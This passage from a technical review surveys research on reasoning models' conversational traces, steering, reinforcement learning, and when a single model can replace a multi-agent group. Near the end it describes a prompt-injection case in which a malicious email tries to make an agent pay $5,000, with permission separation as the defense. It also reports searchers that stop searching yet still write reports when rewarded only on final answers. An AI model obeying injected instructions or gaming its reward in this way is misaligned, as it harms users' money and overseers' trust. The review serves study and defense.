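| Asking and answering a question | 34.5 | 45.9 | 0.63 |
| Shift of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | – | 29.3 | 0.86 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 | 0.66 |

On the same problem and at a similar length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions repeatedly. Kim and colleagues do not list conflict, the behavior most like debate, among the significant differences for DeepSeek-R1. Agreement with the human rater averaged 0.756 across these four behaviors and four broader categories of social role, such as asking for information and reacting negatively. It was lowest for questions, where the models differed most.

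The length adjustment assumes a linear relationship with the logarithm of length. If two models' traces seldom overlap in length, comparing them at "matched" length means extrapolating beyond the data. Still, the instruction-tuned models rarely showed these behaviors at any size from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 showed them more often on harder problems. Length alone seems unlikely to produce differences this large.

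### Voices or self-correction

Gemini also judged how many perspectives each trace contained, completed a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective, described its expertise, and assigned every stretch of text to a perspective. In a chemistry problem it found five perspectives, including a disagreeable "critical verifier". The forum post *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from a chart that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4. The perspectives in reasoning models' traces also varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism, but less in conscientiousness.

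To validate the method, the researchers gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how many voices Gemini would find in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind.

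The judge's definitions make it hard to tell several voices from one voice correcting itself. Its instructions gave "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of conflict between perspectives, and treated a move to a different idea or approach as a shift of perspective. In the chemistry trace, the judge counted two shifts and one conflict in a passage that begins "Upon second thought" and suggests that a compound may have the wrong name, though a chemist working alone could easily have written it. The judge also counted the passage as backtracking, a category for abandoning one approach and trying another. Gemini's counts are good evidence that reasoning models question and correct themselves far more than their counterparts, but much weaker evidence that they do so in several distinct voices.

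### Amplifying a feature for surprise

Counting can't show whether the conversational behavior improves answers, so Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a model. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. One of the 32,768 features responds to words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realization, and about 66 percent of the passages that activate it are conversations. As the model wrote each token, the researchers added this feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h_t$ at one layer:

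$$h'_t = h_t + s\,d.$$

The strength $s$ ranged from −10 to 10. Accuracy fell at more extreme values.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. On 1,024 puzzles, the model solved 27.1 percent without steering, 54.8 percent with $s = 10$, and 23.8 percent with $s = -10$. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviors, as well as checking and backtracking. In one puzzle, the target was 75 and the given numbers were 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model divided by 2.5 and multiplied by 1.5, which weren't among the given numbers. With steering, it tried one combination after another, often writing "wait", until it found $(46 + 54) + (52 - 77)$.

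The steered trace in that example is many times longer, and persistence helps in Countdown because a player can check each attempt immediately. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when comparing behaviors but not when reporting accuracy. The feature may therefore help mainly by keeping the model searching, with a more conversational style as a side effect.

They also steered with randomly chosen features, 300 of them conversational and 300 not. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others, and the surprise feature raised it by far more than either group. But only the conversational features were required to be active near the start of sentences. The start of a sentence often determines whether a model continues its current line of reasoning or begins a new one, so position could account for some of the 4.2 points.

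### Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

The next experiment started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small pretrained model without instruction training, and used reinforcement learning on Countdown with the reward

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{correct format}.$$

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and the model increasingly asked itself questions and contrasted different approaches, even though nothing in the reward favored conversation. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation of conflicting views barely increased. At step 40 the model listed combinations mechanically, but by step 120 it referred to itself as "we" and made remarks like "Again no luck".

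A model can therefore develop patterns resembling a group discussion without being trained on a group's output. The patterns probably come from pretraining text, which contains a lot of human conversation, and the reward may only have made them more common. Whatever their source, if a student model trained on actual debates writes dialogue in its reasoning, that dialogue may not have come from the debates.

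Kim and colleagues then tested whether learning from dialogue first makes this training more effective. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct solved each of 600 Countdown problems in two forms, as a discussion among two to four named personas and as a single line of reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of each small model on each form, using 500 of the problems, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both copies. The table shows accuracy in percent.

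| Model and step of reinforcement learning | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* considers this comparison perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence that dialogue improves reasoning. It also points out that the two Qwen versions ended at almost the same accuracy, while the Llama versions did not. In Qwen, dialogue seems to have sped up learning without raising final accuracy.

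The two sets of solutions have the same problems and answers, but their reasoning may differ. In Kim and colleagues' paired examples, the personas reach 20, notice that the target is 32, and recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the right combination and verifies it. If those examples are typical, the dialogues also taught the model to recover from a failed attempt, which is most of what Countdown requires. A third set of solutions, in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes, would show whether the extra voices matter.

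Fine-tuning on Countdown dialogues also sped up later training on a very different task, telling true political claims from false ones. That experiment compared the dialogue-trained model only with one that had not been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning on monologues might have helped as much.

### Mechanism or style

Kim and colleagues argue that the social organization of reasoning "does not appear to be merely stylistic". They estimate that conversational behaviors and social roles account for more than 20 percent of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage, partly directly and partly by encouraging checking, backtracking and setting subgoals. The estimate comes from a structural equation model, a statistical method that divides an effect among possible intermediate causes.

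That share is a causal estimate only if no other factor causes both the conversation and the accuracy. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to keep searching after a failure, which would improve its answers and also add sentences to its traces that the judge labels as conflict. The split between social and cognitive causes is also uncertain, because the same sentence can count as both conflict and backtracking.

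Two of the researchers have since made the claim more strongly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which states that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage. The original paper concluded only that this structure "might not be epiphenomenal", and it took no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

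One way to test the stylistic reading is to stop a model from using conversational words. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked "wait", "but", "alternatively", "check" and similar words while QwQ-32B, one of the two models Kim and colleagues analyzed, solved competition mathematics problems. Accuracy went from 91.3 to 95.5 percent on one test, from 73.3 to 71.3 on another and from 66.7 to 68.0 on a third, and the traces became 16 to 31 percent shorter. The words seem largely dispensable, but the ban didn't eliminate self-correction. In a sample trace, another model, Qwen3-32B, still checked its work at two points.

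Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined this separation more directly, using two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They blocked a longer list of words that included "maybe" and "we". The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by about two to three points on three of four benchmarks and fell by 1.7 on the fourth. On school mathematics problems, almost all of its answers that had contained checking or reconsideration still did. In one answer, the model wrote that there must be a mistake and reread the problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on mathematics with the words blocked, and its accuracy on competition problems fell from 15.1 to 10.1 percent.

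These gains may also come partly from the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which favors a model that reaches its answer sooner. Kaur and colleagues' distilled models looked better under short limits for the same reason. Blocking random words usually lowered accuracy more than blocking the conversational ones, so the conversational words do have some special role, perhaps in prompting checks that the model often doesn't need.

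A further possibility is that some of the checking itself has little effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace influences the final answer. For a step $s$, they compared the model's probability of giving its original answer with the step intact and with its numbers slightly altered. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which gives a difference $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$, and once with the earlier steps altered too, which gives $\Delta_{\text{altered}}$. The score is

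$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac12\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

Suppose a model checks its arithmetic near the end of its reasoning. If altering the check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and leaves it at 0.20 when they are not, the score is 0.005. The model barely uses the check, even though it looks like a second opinion. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and more than 30 percent of those by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or lower.

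Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, though some were self-checks, so the result isn't specific to dialogue. But it means a critical remark in a trace may not have changed anything. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark for sudden changes of approach during reasoning, cites a 2026 study by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro as evidence that such changes don't necessarily improve performance.

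In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of four models for eight roles that might act as separate voices in reasoning, such as planner, explorer and verifier. They found a direction for each role by comparing activations under prompts that encouraged it and prompts that discouraged it, then tracked all eight as the model reasoned. The eight directions overlapped heavily, amounting to only about two to four independent ones. The directions predicted whether an answer was correct, but not clearly better than random directions did. In two of the four models, ranking the roles by how common they were matched a judge's paragraph labels better than picking the most active role did.

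Steering particular roles at particular times raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models and lowered it by 14.5 points in the fourth. These roles are stages of problem-solving, so the experiment doesn't rule out the contrasting personalities that Kim and colleagues describe.

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists three explanations compatible with Kim and colleagues' results. Models may repeat patterns of speech that help reasoning, they may represent distinct reasoners internally, or they may combine competing hypotheses in a way that only reads like conversation. In the experiments on blocked words, models kept checking their reasoning, which counts against the first explanation but is compatible with both of the others. The advantage of dialogue over monologue in fine-tuning is the hardest result to dismiss as style, but none of these later studies repeated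 the comparison with a monologue that contains the same mistakes and corrections.

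## Theory of which groups a single model can replace

A model that argues with itself still has one set of weights, one context and one stream of text. A group can have several of each. If some of the group's advantage depends on this, no training could move that part into a single model. Several papers from 2026 study which groups have this kind of advantage. Most of them examine what one model can do with the right prompt, so their results need adjusting before they apply to training.

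### Conditions for an exact replacement

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, calls a group compilable if a single agent can replace it exactly. The single agent must give every answer $y$ to every task $x$ as often as the group $\mathcal{M}$ does:

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x) = P_{\Phi(\mathcal{M})}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $\Phi(\mathcal{M})$ is the single agent that the conversion produces. According to Li, a group is compilable if and only if it meets three conditions:

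1. The agents can act one after another without any loss of information.
2. Each agent's output depends only on a history that all of them share.
3. All the agents run on the same underlying model.

For example, a planner, a solver and a checker might work in turn on one transcript, each of them a copy of GPT-4o-mini. One copy could write the plan, the solution and the check itself, and at each point it would have the same text in front of it as the separate agent had. Li classifies six common designs:

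| Group design | How it works | Compilable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its work to the next | Yes |
| Router and workers | One agent assigns the work and another combines the results | Yes |
| Writer and critic | Two agents alternate between drafting and criticizing | Yes |
| Debate | Agents argue for opposing sides | No |
| Parallel sampling | Agents answer independently and the system picks the best answer | No |
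| Private information | Agents have information that the others lack | No |

The table doesn't quite follow from the three conditions. Li rules out debate because the agents have adversarial objectives, but none of the conditions mentions objectives. Two copies of a model that debate by taking turns on a shared transcript meet all three, and their opposing aims are only different instructions.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a reason to count such a debate as replaceable. It compares a workflow whose agents are separate copies of one model with a single copy that takes on each agent's system prompt in turn. If the single copy receives the same visible text and uses the same sampling settings, it produces the same distribution over entire transcripts. It may also take less compute, because it processes the overlapping parts of the agents' contexts only once. The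 result shows that the separate agents are unnecessary, but a program still has to switch the prompts and decide whose turn it is.

Parallel sampling is similar. A program can call one model five times without showing it the earlier answers, and the answers will be as independent as those of five copies. A model can't do this within one continuous text, because each new answer depends on the earlier ones.

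### A small test with prompted skills

Li also tested the conversion on three groups of three or four GPT-4o-mini agents. In the single-agent version, one call to the model did all the work in labeled sections such as "decompose", "solve" and "verify".

| Task | Group accuracy, % | Single-call accuracy, % | Group tokens | Single-call tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94 | 92 | 1,407 | 616 |
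| HumanEval (programming) | 100 | 100 | 1,400 | 749 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 84 | 88 | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single call used about 54 percent fewer tokens and took about half the time. These savings are large enough to believe, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence of equivalence. The programming test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so both scores of 100 mean little. There is also no score for GPT-4o-mini answering without any roles or sections, so the group may have had no advantage to preserve. The definition also requires equal output distributions, which similar accuracy doesn't establish.

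The experiment involved no training. The skills are written instructions in the prompt, so the conversion replaces a large scaffold with a smaller one.

The smaller scaffold becomes less reliable as its list of skills grows. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o picked the right skill more than 90 percent of the time from lists of up to 20, but only about 20 percent of the time from a list of 200. Similar descriptions caused much of the drop. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but replacing half of them with near-duplicates of the others lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points. A trained student doesn't choose from a list, so it may avoid this problem, though it still has to recognize what kind of work a task calls for.

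### How training relaxes the conditions

The same-model condition matters much less once training is allowed, because a student can imitate text from different models. MAGDI's student, for instance, learned from GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2.

Training also loosens the requirement that agents act in sequence, because the definition concerns only the final answer. If that answer depends only on the task and chance, the group has some distribution $P(y \mid x)$, and a student can be trained toward it without repeating the steps that produced it. Whether the student can learn this distribution depends on its capacity. Five agents may write thousands of tokens to reach an answer, and a small model that has to reply immediately may be unable to compute it.

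Developers also usually want equal accuracy, which is a weaker requirement than equal distributions. A group and a student that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly could fail on different questions and disagree on as many as 40 of them. MAGDI and AgentArk could distill debates, although the table rules debate out, because they aimed for a student about as accurate as the group and did not require it to give the same answers.

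The shared-history condition partly survives. Some private information is fixed in advance, like a manual that only one agent has in its context, and training can put that into the student's weights. Training can't do the same for information that reaches one agent while the group is working, such as the policy records that the distilled insurance agent lacked. If $z$ is such information, the group's answers to $x$ average over it:

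$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

Suppose 30 percent of patients are allergic to penicillin, and one agent can look up patients' records, so the group always identifies the allergic patients correctly. A student without access to the records that matched the group's output distribution would call 30 percent of patients allergic, but at random, and would be right $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58$ percent of the time. If $x$ doesn't include the record, this student would still satisfy the definition of an exact replacement. Equal output distributions therefore guarantee a usable substitute only when $x$ contains all the relevant information.

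Having most of the private information may not help either. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives the example of three agents that each see one random bit, where the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. A model that sees only two of the bits can do no better than guess.

The obvious remedy is to put all the information in one model's context, if it fits and the rules allow it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared this with a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choosing between four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favored a wrong candidate. Six more criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The debate reached the right answer 18.2 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. One copy with all the criteria was right 92.5 percent of the time and used 777 tokens. The debaters mentioned all of their private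 criteria on only 6 percent of the problems. Stronger models might share information better, but a group clearly doesn't always use the private information its members have.

### The data-processing argument for a single model

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that splitting work among agents can only lose information. Their argument goes as follows:

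1. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $C$ the full context available to a single model, including its reasoning so far.
2. In a group, the agent that gives the final answer works from messages $M$ that other agents wrote. The messages are a function of the context, $M = g(C)$, possibly with some randomness.
3. Anyone who knows $C$ therefore learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives
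$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$
where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.
4. Take any rule for turning messages into answers. A model with $C$ can generate the same messages itself and apply the same rule, so it can match that rule's error rate.
5. The lowest achievable error from the full context is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable error from the messages, $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.

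In the earlier example of a 500-page contract, page 40 might limit the damages that one side can claim, and page 460 might remove the limit in certain cases. The agents that read these pages could each omit their clause from their summary because it looks routine on its own. An agent that combines the summaries then can't detect the conflict, but a model that reads the whole contract might notice it.

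*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) proves a similar result for any one-way network of agents. A decision-maker that sees every agent's output can do at least as well as one that sees only what the network passes on. The paper concludes that hierarchies are useful only because something prevents full centralization, usually the size of the context window. A model with a window of $W$ tokens can read at most $\lfloor W/m \rfloor$ reports of $m$ tokens each. With a 128,000-token window and 4,000-token reports, the limit is 32 reports, so a larger group needs intermediate agents to summarize.

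The inequality is sound, but it compares the best possible use of $C$ with the best possible use of $M$, and real models fall short of both. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version for groups whose members all have the same evidence, and points out that it doesn't imply that debate is worse than a single answer. A model with limited computation can improve by thinking longer or sampling more often, and debate is one way to use extra computation. The inequality doesn't include a token budget, so Tran and Kiela restrict their claim to groups and single models with the same budget.

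They also assume that the single model makes full use of its context. To relax this, they let $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ be the part of the context that the model can effectively use, where a higher $\alpha$ means more degradation. The theorem still guarantees $I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; \tilde{C}_\alpha)$, but it no longer determines whether $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ or $M$ is more informative. If a single model overlooks most of a long document, a group of models that each read part of it may preserve more of the information relevant to $Y$.

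The argument also depends on the messages coming entirely from $C$. An agent that searches a database or runs a program brings in evidence that the single model doesn't have. Tran and Kiela leave tools out of their study, so the argument is no reason to remove an agent that gathers such evidence.

### Experiments with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested these predictions on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, two Gemini 2.5 models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, and a group had to divide its tokens among its members. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the single model and three of the five group designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and workers solve them in order.

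| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Sequential workers | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, neither the single model nor the groups reason usefully, and two of the three groups score higher than the single model. At every larger budget the single model has the highest average, but its lead over debate falls to 0.6 points at 10,000 tokens. Debate does better than the single model on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 45.8 percent against 42.8 at the largest budget. The results are good evidence that a single model is a sensible default for this kind of question, and weaker evidence that it is better than debate.

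Models also didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. The Gemini models tended to stop thinking early when they worked alone, so the groups often produced more reasoning under the same limit. This makes the single model's results look slightly better than the table suggests.

Comparing accuracy can also obscure which questions each system gets right. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone and the sequential group got the same 265 right. The single model got another 124 that the group missed, and the group got 72 that the single model missed. Replacing the group with the single model would raise the score but lose those 72 correct answers.

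Tran and Kiela tested the prediction about degraded context by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single model beat the sequential group when 30 percent of tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but lost to it at 70 percent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single model stayed ahead throughout. Long documents resemble text with distracting sentences much more than text with random tokens, so the experiment only modestly supports the idea that groups help with long contexts in practice.

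Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed nine published studies, including this one, and found the same pattern more widely. Groups were on average 4.2 points less accurate than a single model that sampled several answers or had a matched budget, and they were not ahead in 74 percent of the comparisons. Of 123 group results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat several sampled answers. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of groups, so the averages probably understate how often groups help. The results still show that a group's advantage over one answer often comes from sampling more.

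### When leaving out context helps

The data-processing argument treats everything a message leaves out as a possible loss. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, add the possibility that leaving things out helps the next agent. They first show that a group whose members can pass on unlimited text can reproduce any single agent, simply by forwarding everything. Any difference between the two must then come from compression. If one worker has context $M_i$ and passes on a shorter message $m_i$, they write the group's gain at that step as

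$$G_i = H(M_i \mid m_i) - \beta\,\Delta_i(m_i).$$

The term $H(M_i \mid m_i)$ is the amount of context that the message leaves out, and $\Delta_i(m_i)$ is the lost information that the next worker needed. The factor $\beta$ is larger for more capable models, which are less affected by irrelevant text and so gain less from its removal.

They compared groups with a single model that followed the same series of subtasks but kept the whole history in its context. The table gives the group's gain over the single model in percentage points.

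| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | The location of an object | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (gathering facts) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner (common sense) | Little beyond its own part | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product details and browsing history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
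| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact names, times and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner (hard constraints) | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The strongest model gained little where a short message was enough, and lost a lot on the travel constraints, where each decision depends on the whole trip. The pattern fits the theory, but the formula is weak evidence for it. The formula follows from an objective that counts all omitted context as a benefit, and Yu and colleagues used model size as a stand-in for $\beta$ instead of measuring it. They also judged from each task's structure how much information its messages needed.

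The group's measured gain also depends on the baseline, because a single model usually did worse when the task was divided into subtasks. Compared with an ordinary single agent on ALFWorld, the group scored 17.9 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5 points higher with GPT-4o-mini, but 0.8 points lower with Qwen3.5-27B. For a weak model, part of a group's value is that it keeps distracting text away from each member. Training could plausibly teach a model to ignore such text, since stronger models already seem to do so, but none of these experiments tested this.

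### What a vote adds, and what distilling it keeps

Voting is the easiest kind of group to analyze exactly. Suppose each of five agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and the group takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

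Five agents that are right 70 percent of the time are therefore right 83.7 percent of the time together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues represent this with a number $\rho$. With probability $\rho$ all the agents share one answer, and otherwise they answer independently. If $p$ is one agent's accuracy and $V$ is the accuracy of an independent vote, the majority is right with probability

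$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,V.$$

If the agents share an answer half the time, the majority vote's accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.837$, or 76.8 percent. If they always share an answer, it is 70 percent, the same as a single agent's.

A developer could train a student on the majority answers. If the student alone matches the five-copy vote, it gains 13.7 points when the copies answer independently, 6.8 points when they share an answer half the time, and nothing when they always do. It also needs one answer instead of five. The gain depends on which mistakes the model makes. A vote removes random arithmetic slips because different copies slip in different places. If the model has learned the wrong date for a battle, all five copies will give that date and the student will learn it again from their vote.

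The developer might then hope to improve accuracy again by taking a majority vote among five copies of the student. If the copies made independent errors at 83.7 percent accuracy, their majority would be right 96.7 percent of the time. But training on one majority answer per question pushes the student to give that answer every time, which removes the disagreement that made the first vote useful. If the copies always agree, their majority is right 83.7 percent of the time, the same as a single copy. A real student would probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how much its answers still vary after training.

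This may be why Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing in AgentArk from debates among its own copies, although the score of the debating group is unknown. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a way to estimate the problem in advance. For $K$ agents whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the number of independent agents with the same averaging effect is

$$K_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho},$$

so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

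Discussion among copies of a model can make their errors more correlated. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions, five copies all agreed on a wrong answer after 16.4 percent of debates, compared with 2.4 percent of the time for five independent answers. Debate used more tokens than a vote among independent samples but was no more accurate (56.7 percent versus 58.1 percent).

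Distilling only the majority answer also loses information about how much the independent answers agreed. A 3–2 vote suggests that the model is unsure and a 5–0 vote is somewhat reassuring, but a student trained only on the winning answers gets the same kind of label in both cases. Training it on each answer's share of the votes would preserve more of this information, although the student's stated confidence would still be a prediction rather than the result of new attempts.

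### Why different models add more than copies

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured how much the members of a group need to differ. They built groups of 2 to 16 agents from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and gave the agents either the same instructions or different personas. When the agents voted, 16 identical agents averaged 65.3 percent accuracy over seven benchmarks, two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7 percent, and the best diverse group averaged 76.9 percent. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents. Results were similar when the agents debated.

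Their explanation is that a group can supply at most $H(Y \mid X)$ of information about the answer, which is the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. Each agent reduces that uncertainty only by contributing something the others haven't. In their model, if each new line of reasoning has a 30 percent chance of supplying any given missing piece of evidence, four lines leave 24 percent of the evidence missing and eight leave 6 percent. Sixteen copies that reason in nearly the same way may amount to only one or two lines of reasoning.

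The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest, but a developer would pick the best model. The experiments also don't cover tools or larger models.

The result suggests that a student can learn more from a group of different models than from a group of copies, because the models' differences are in their weights and appear in the text they write. But every copy of the student has the same weights, so running several copies doesn't restore that variety. A developer who needs variety in use would have to keep the different models or train several different students.

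### Sorting what groups do

A single model can take on different roles in turn, and critique is mostly a matter of roles. The harder question is whether the critique improves anything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a round of discussion with two probabilities. A wrong agent becomes right with probability $\tau_{i \to c}$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $\tau_{c \to i}$. Discussion then raises accuracy only if it starts below

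$$p^* = \frac{\tau_{i \to c}}{\tau_{i \to c} + \tau_{c \to i}}.$$

If critics correct 30 percent of wrong answers and talk agents out of 10 percent of right ones, discussion helps only models that start below a threshold of 75 percent accuracy. A model that starts at 60 percent rises to 66 after one round, and one that starts at 85 percent falls to 81. A student distilled from the second discussion would learn to be less accurate. A reliable outside check, such as a test suite that rejects bad changes to a program, moves the threshold toward 100 percent.

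Division of labor is partly a behavior that a model can learn and partly a way around the limited size of its context window. A single model can learn to break a job into parts and do them in order, but if the material doesn't fit in its context window, it still needs outside storage or other agents to hold the rest. Several copies of the model could also learn to divide the work among themselves, but they would still be a group rather than a single model.

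Groups that work in parallel can also finish sooner than a single agent. Five agents that each read 100 pages of a contract need roughly a fifth of the time that one agent needs for all 500, plus the time to combine their reports. Training might shorten the single agent's reasoning, but the agent would still have to read everything. The groups in Li's test worked in sequence, so they lacked this advantage, and the single call that replaced them was faster.

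Separate permissions are the clearest example of what weights can't replace. Suppose one agent reads customers' emails but can't make payments, and another makes payments but never sees an email. A malicious email that says "send $5,000 to this account" can't directly reach the agent with access to the money. If one model does both jobs, training can make it more likely to refuse, but a clever enough email may still persuade it to pay. The separation protected the money without depending on either agent's judgment, because the agent that read the email couldn't make payments.

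| What the group does | Can one model's weights carry it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Mostly | One model can write a draft, objections and a revision in turn, but results from outside tests have to come from outside. |
| Role-switching | Yes | Roles played by one model differ only in their instructions, and a student can learn the effects of instructions. |
| Division of labor | Partly | A model can learn to split a task and do the parts in order, but training doesn't enlarge its context window. |
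| Independent sampling | Only the average benefit | A student can learn the majority answer, but answers written in one text influence one another, and copies of the student tend to share its errors. |
| Private information | Only if it is fixed before training | Weights can't contain a record or message that first becomes available while the model is in use. |
| Parallel speed | No | Working on several parts at once takes several running copies. |
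| Separate permissions | No | The protection comes from what each agent is unable to access, and training changes only what a model tends to do. |

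## Groups whose members are trained to coordinate

A developer who can't replace a group with one model, for instance because its members need separate permissions, can still train the members to need less direction. The five contract reviewers would then divide up the pages themselves, even after the developer removed the program that assigned pages to them.

Several recent experiments train whole groups, and what their results show depends on what the researchers removed before the final test. They might remove the source of training feedback (a teacher, judge or verifier), the role prompts, or the coordinator that decides who acts and when. Nearly all training ends by removing the source of feedback, so good performance without it shows only that the training worked. To learn whether a group can sustain its own organization, researchers have to remove the role prompts or the coordinator.

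### A search team that learns from a teacher

*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a team that answers factual questions by searching a text collection. A leader splits the question into smaller ones, searchers look these up and write reports, and an answerer replies using the reports the leader selects. One model, Qwen3-4B, plays every role, and a prompt specifies which.

The final answer is a poor guide for training searchers, because a good report earns nothing if the leader ignores it. The researchers therefore trained the team in two stages:

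1. They trained a copy of the model in a simpler arrangement, with one searcher, one answerer and no leader, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. This copy became the teacher, with fixed weights.
2. A fresh copy of the original model then played the whole team. The leader earned a reward mostly for the team's success, and the answerer for its own correct answers. The searchers learned from the teacher.

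Each token $a_t$ that a searcher writes gets the training weight

$$A_t = \beta\,\big[\log T(a_t) - \log S(a_t)\big],$$

where $T(a_t)$ is the teacher's probability for the token, $S(a_t)$ is the probability that the student gave it when writing it, and $\beta$ is 0.01. Training makes the token more likely if the teacher favors it more than the student did. Both models see the same preceding text, including the role prompt, so this isn't context distillation. The teacher's only advantage is its practice at searching.

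The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions, in percent.

| System | How the searchers learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher and answerer | Untrained | 25.09 |
| Searcher and answerer (the teacher) | Reward for correct answers | 36.07 |
| Full team | Untrained | 28.60 |
| Full team | Reward based partly on a model's grades | 34.62 |
| Full team | From the teacher | 38.68 |
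| Full team | From an untrained teacher | 29.50 |
| Full team | No direct training | 29.82 |
| Full team | Reward for correct final answers | 17.78 |

In the last row, the searchers that learned only from the final answer stopped searching. None of the 20,000 test runs contains a search, although nearly all contain reports.

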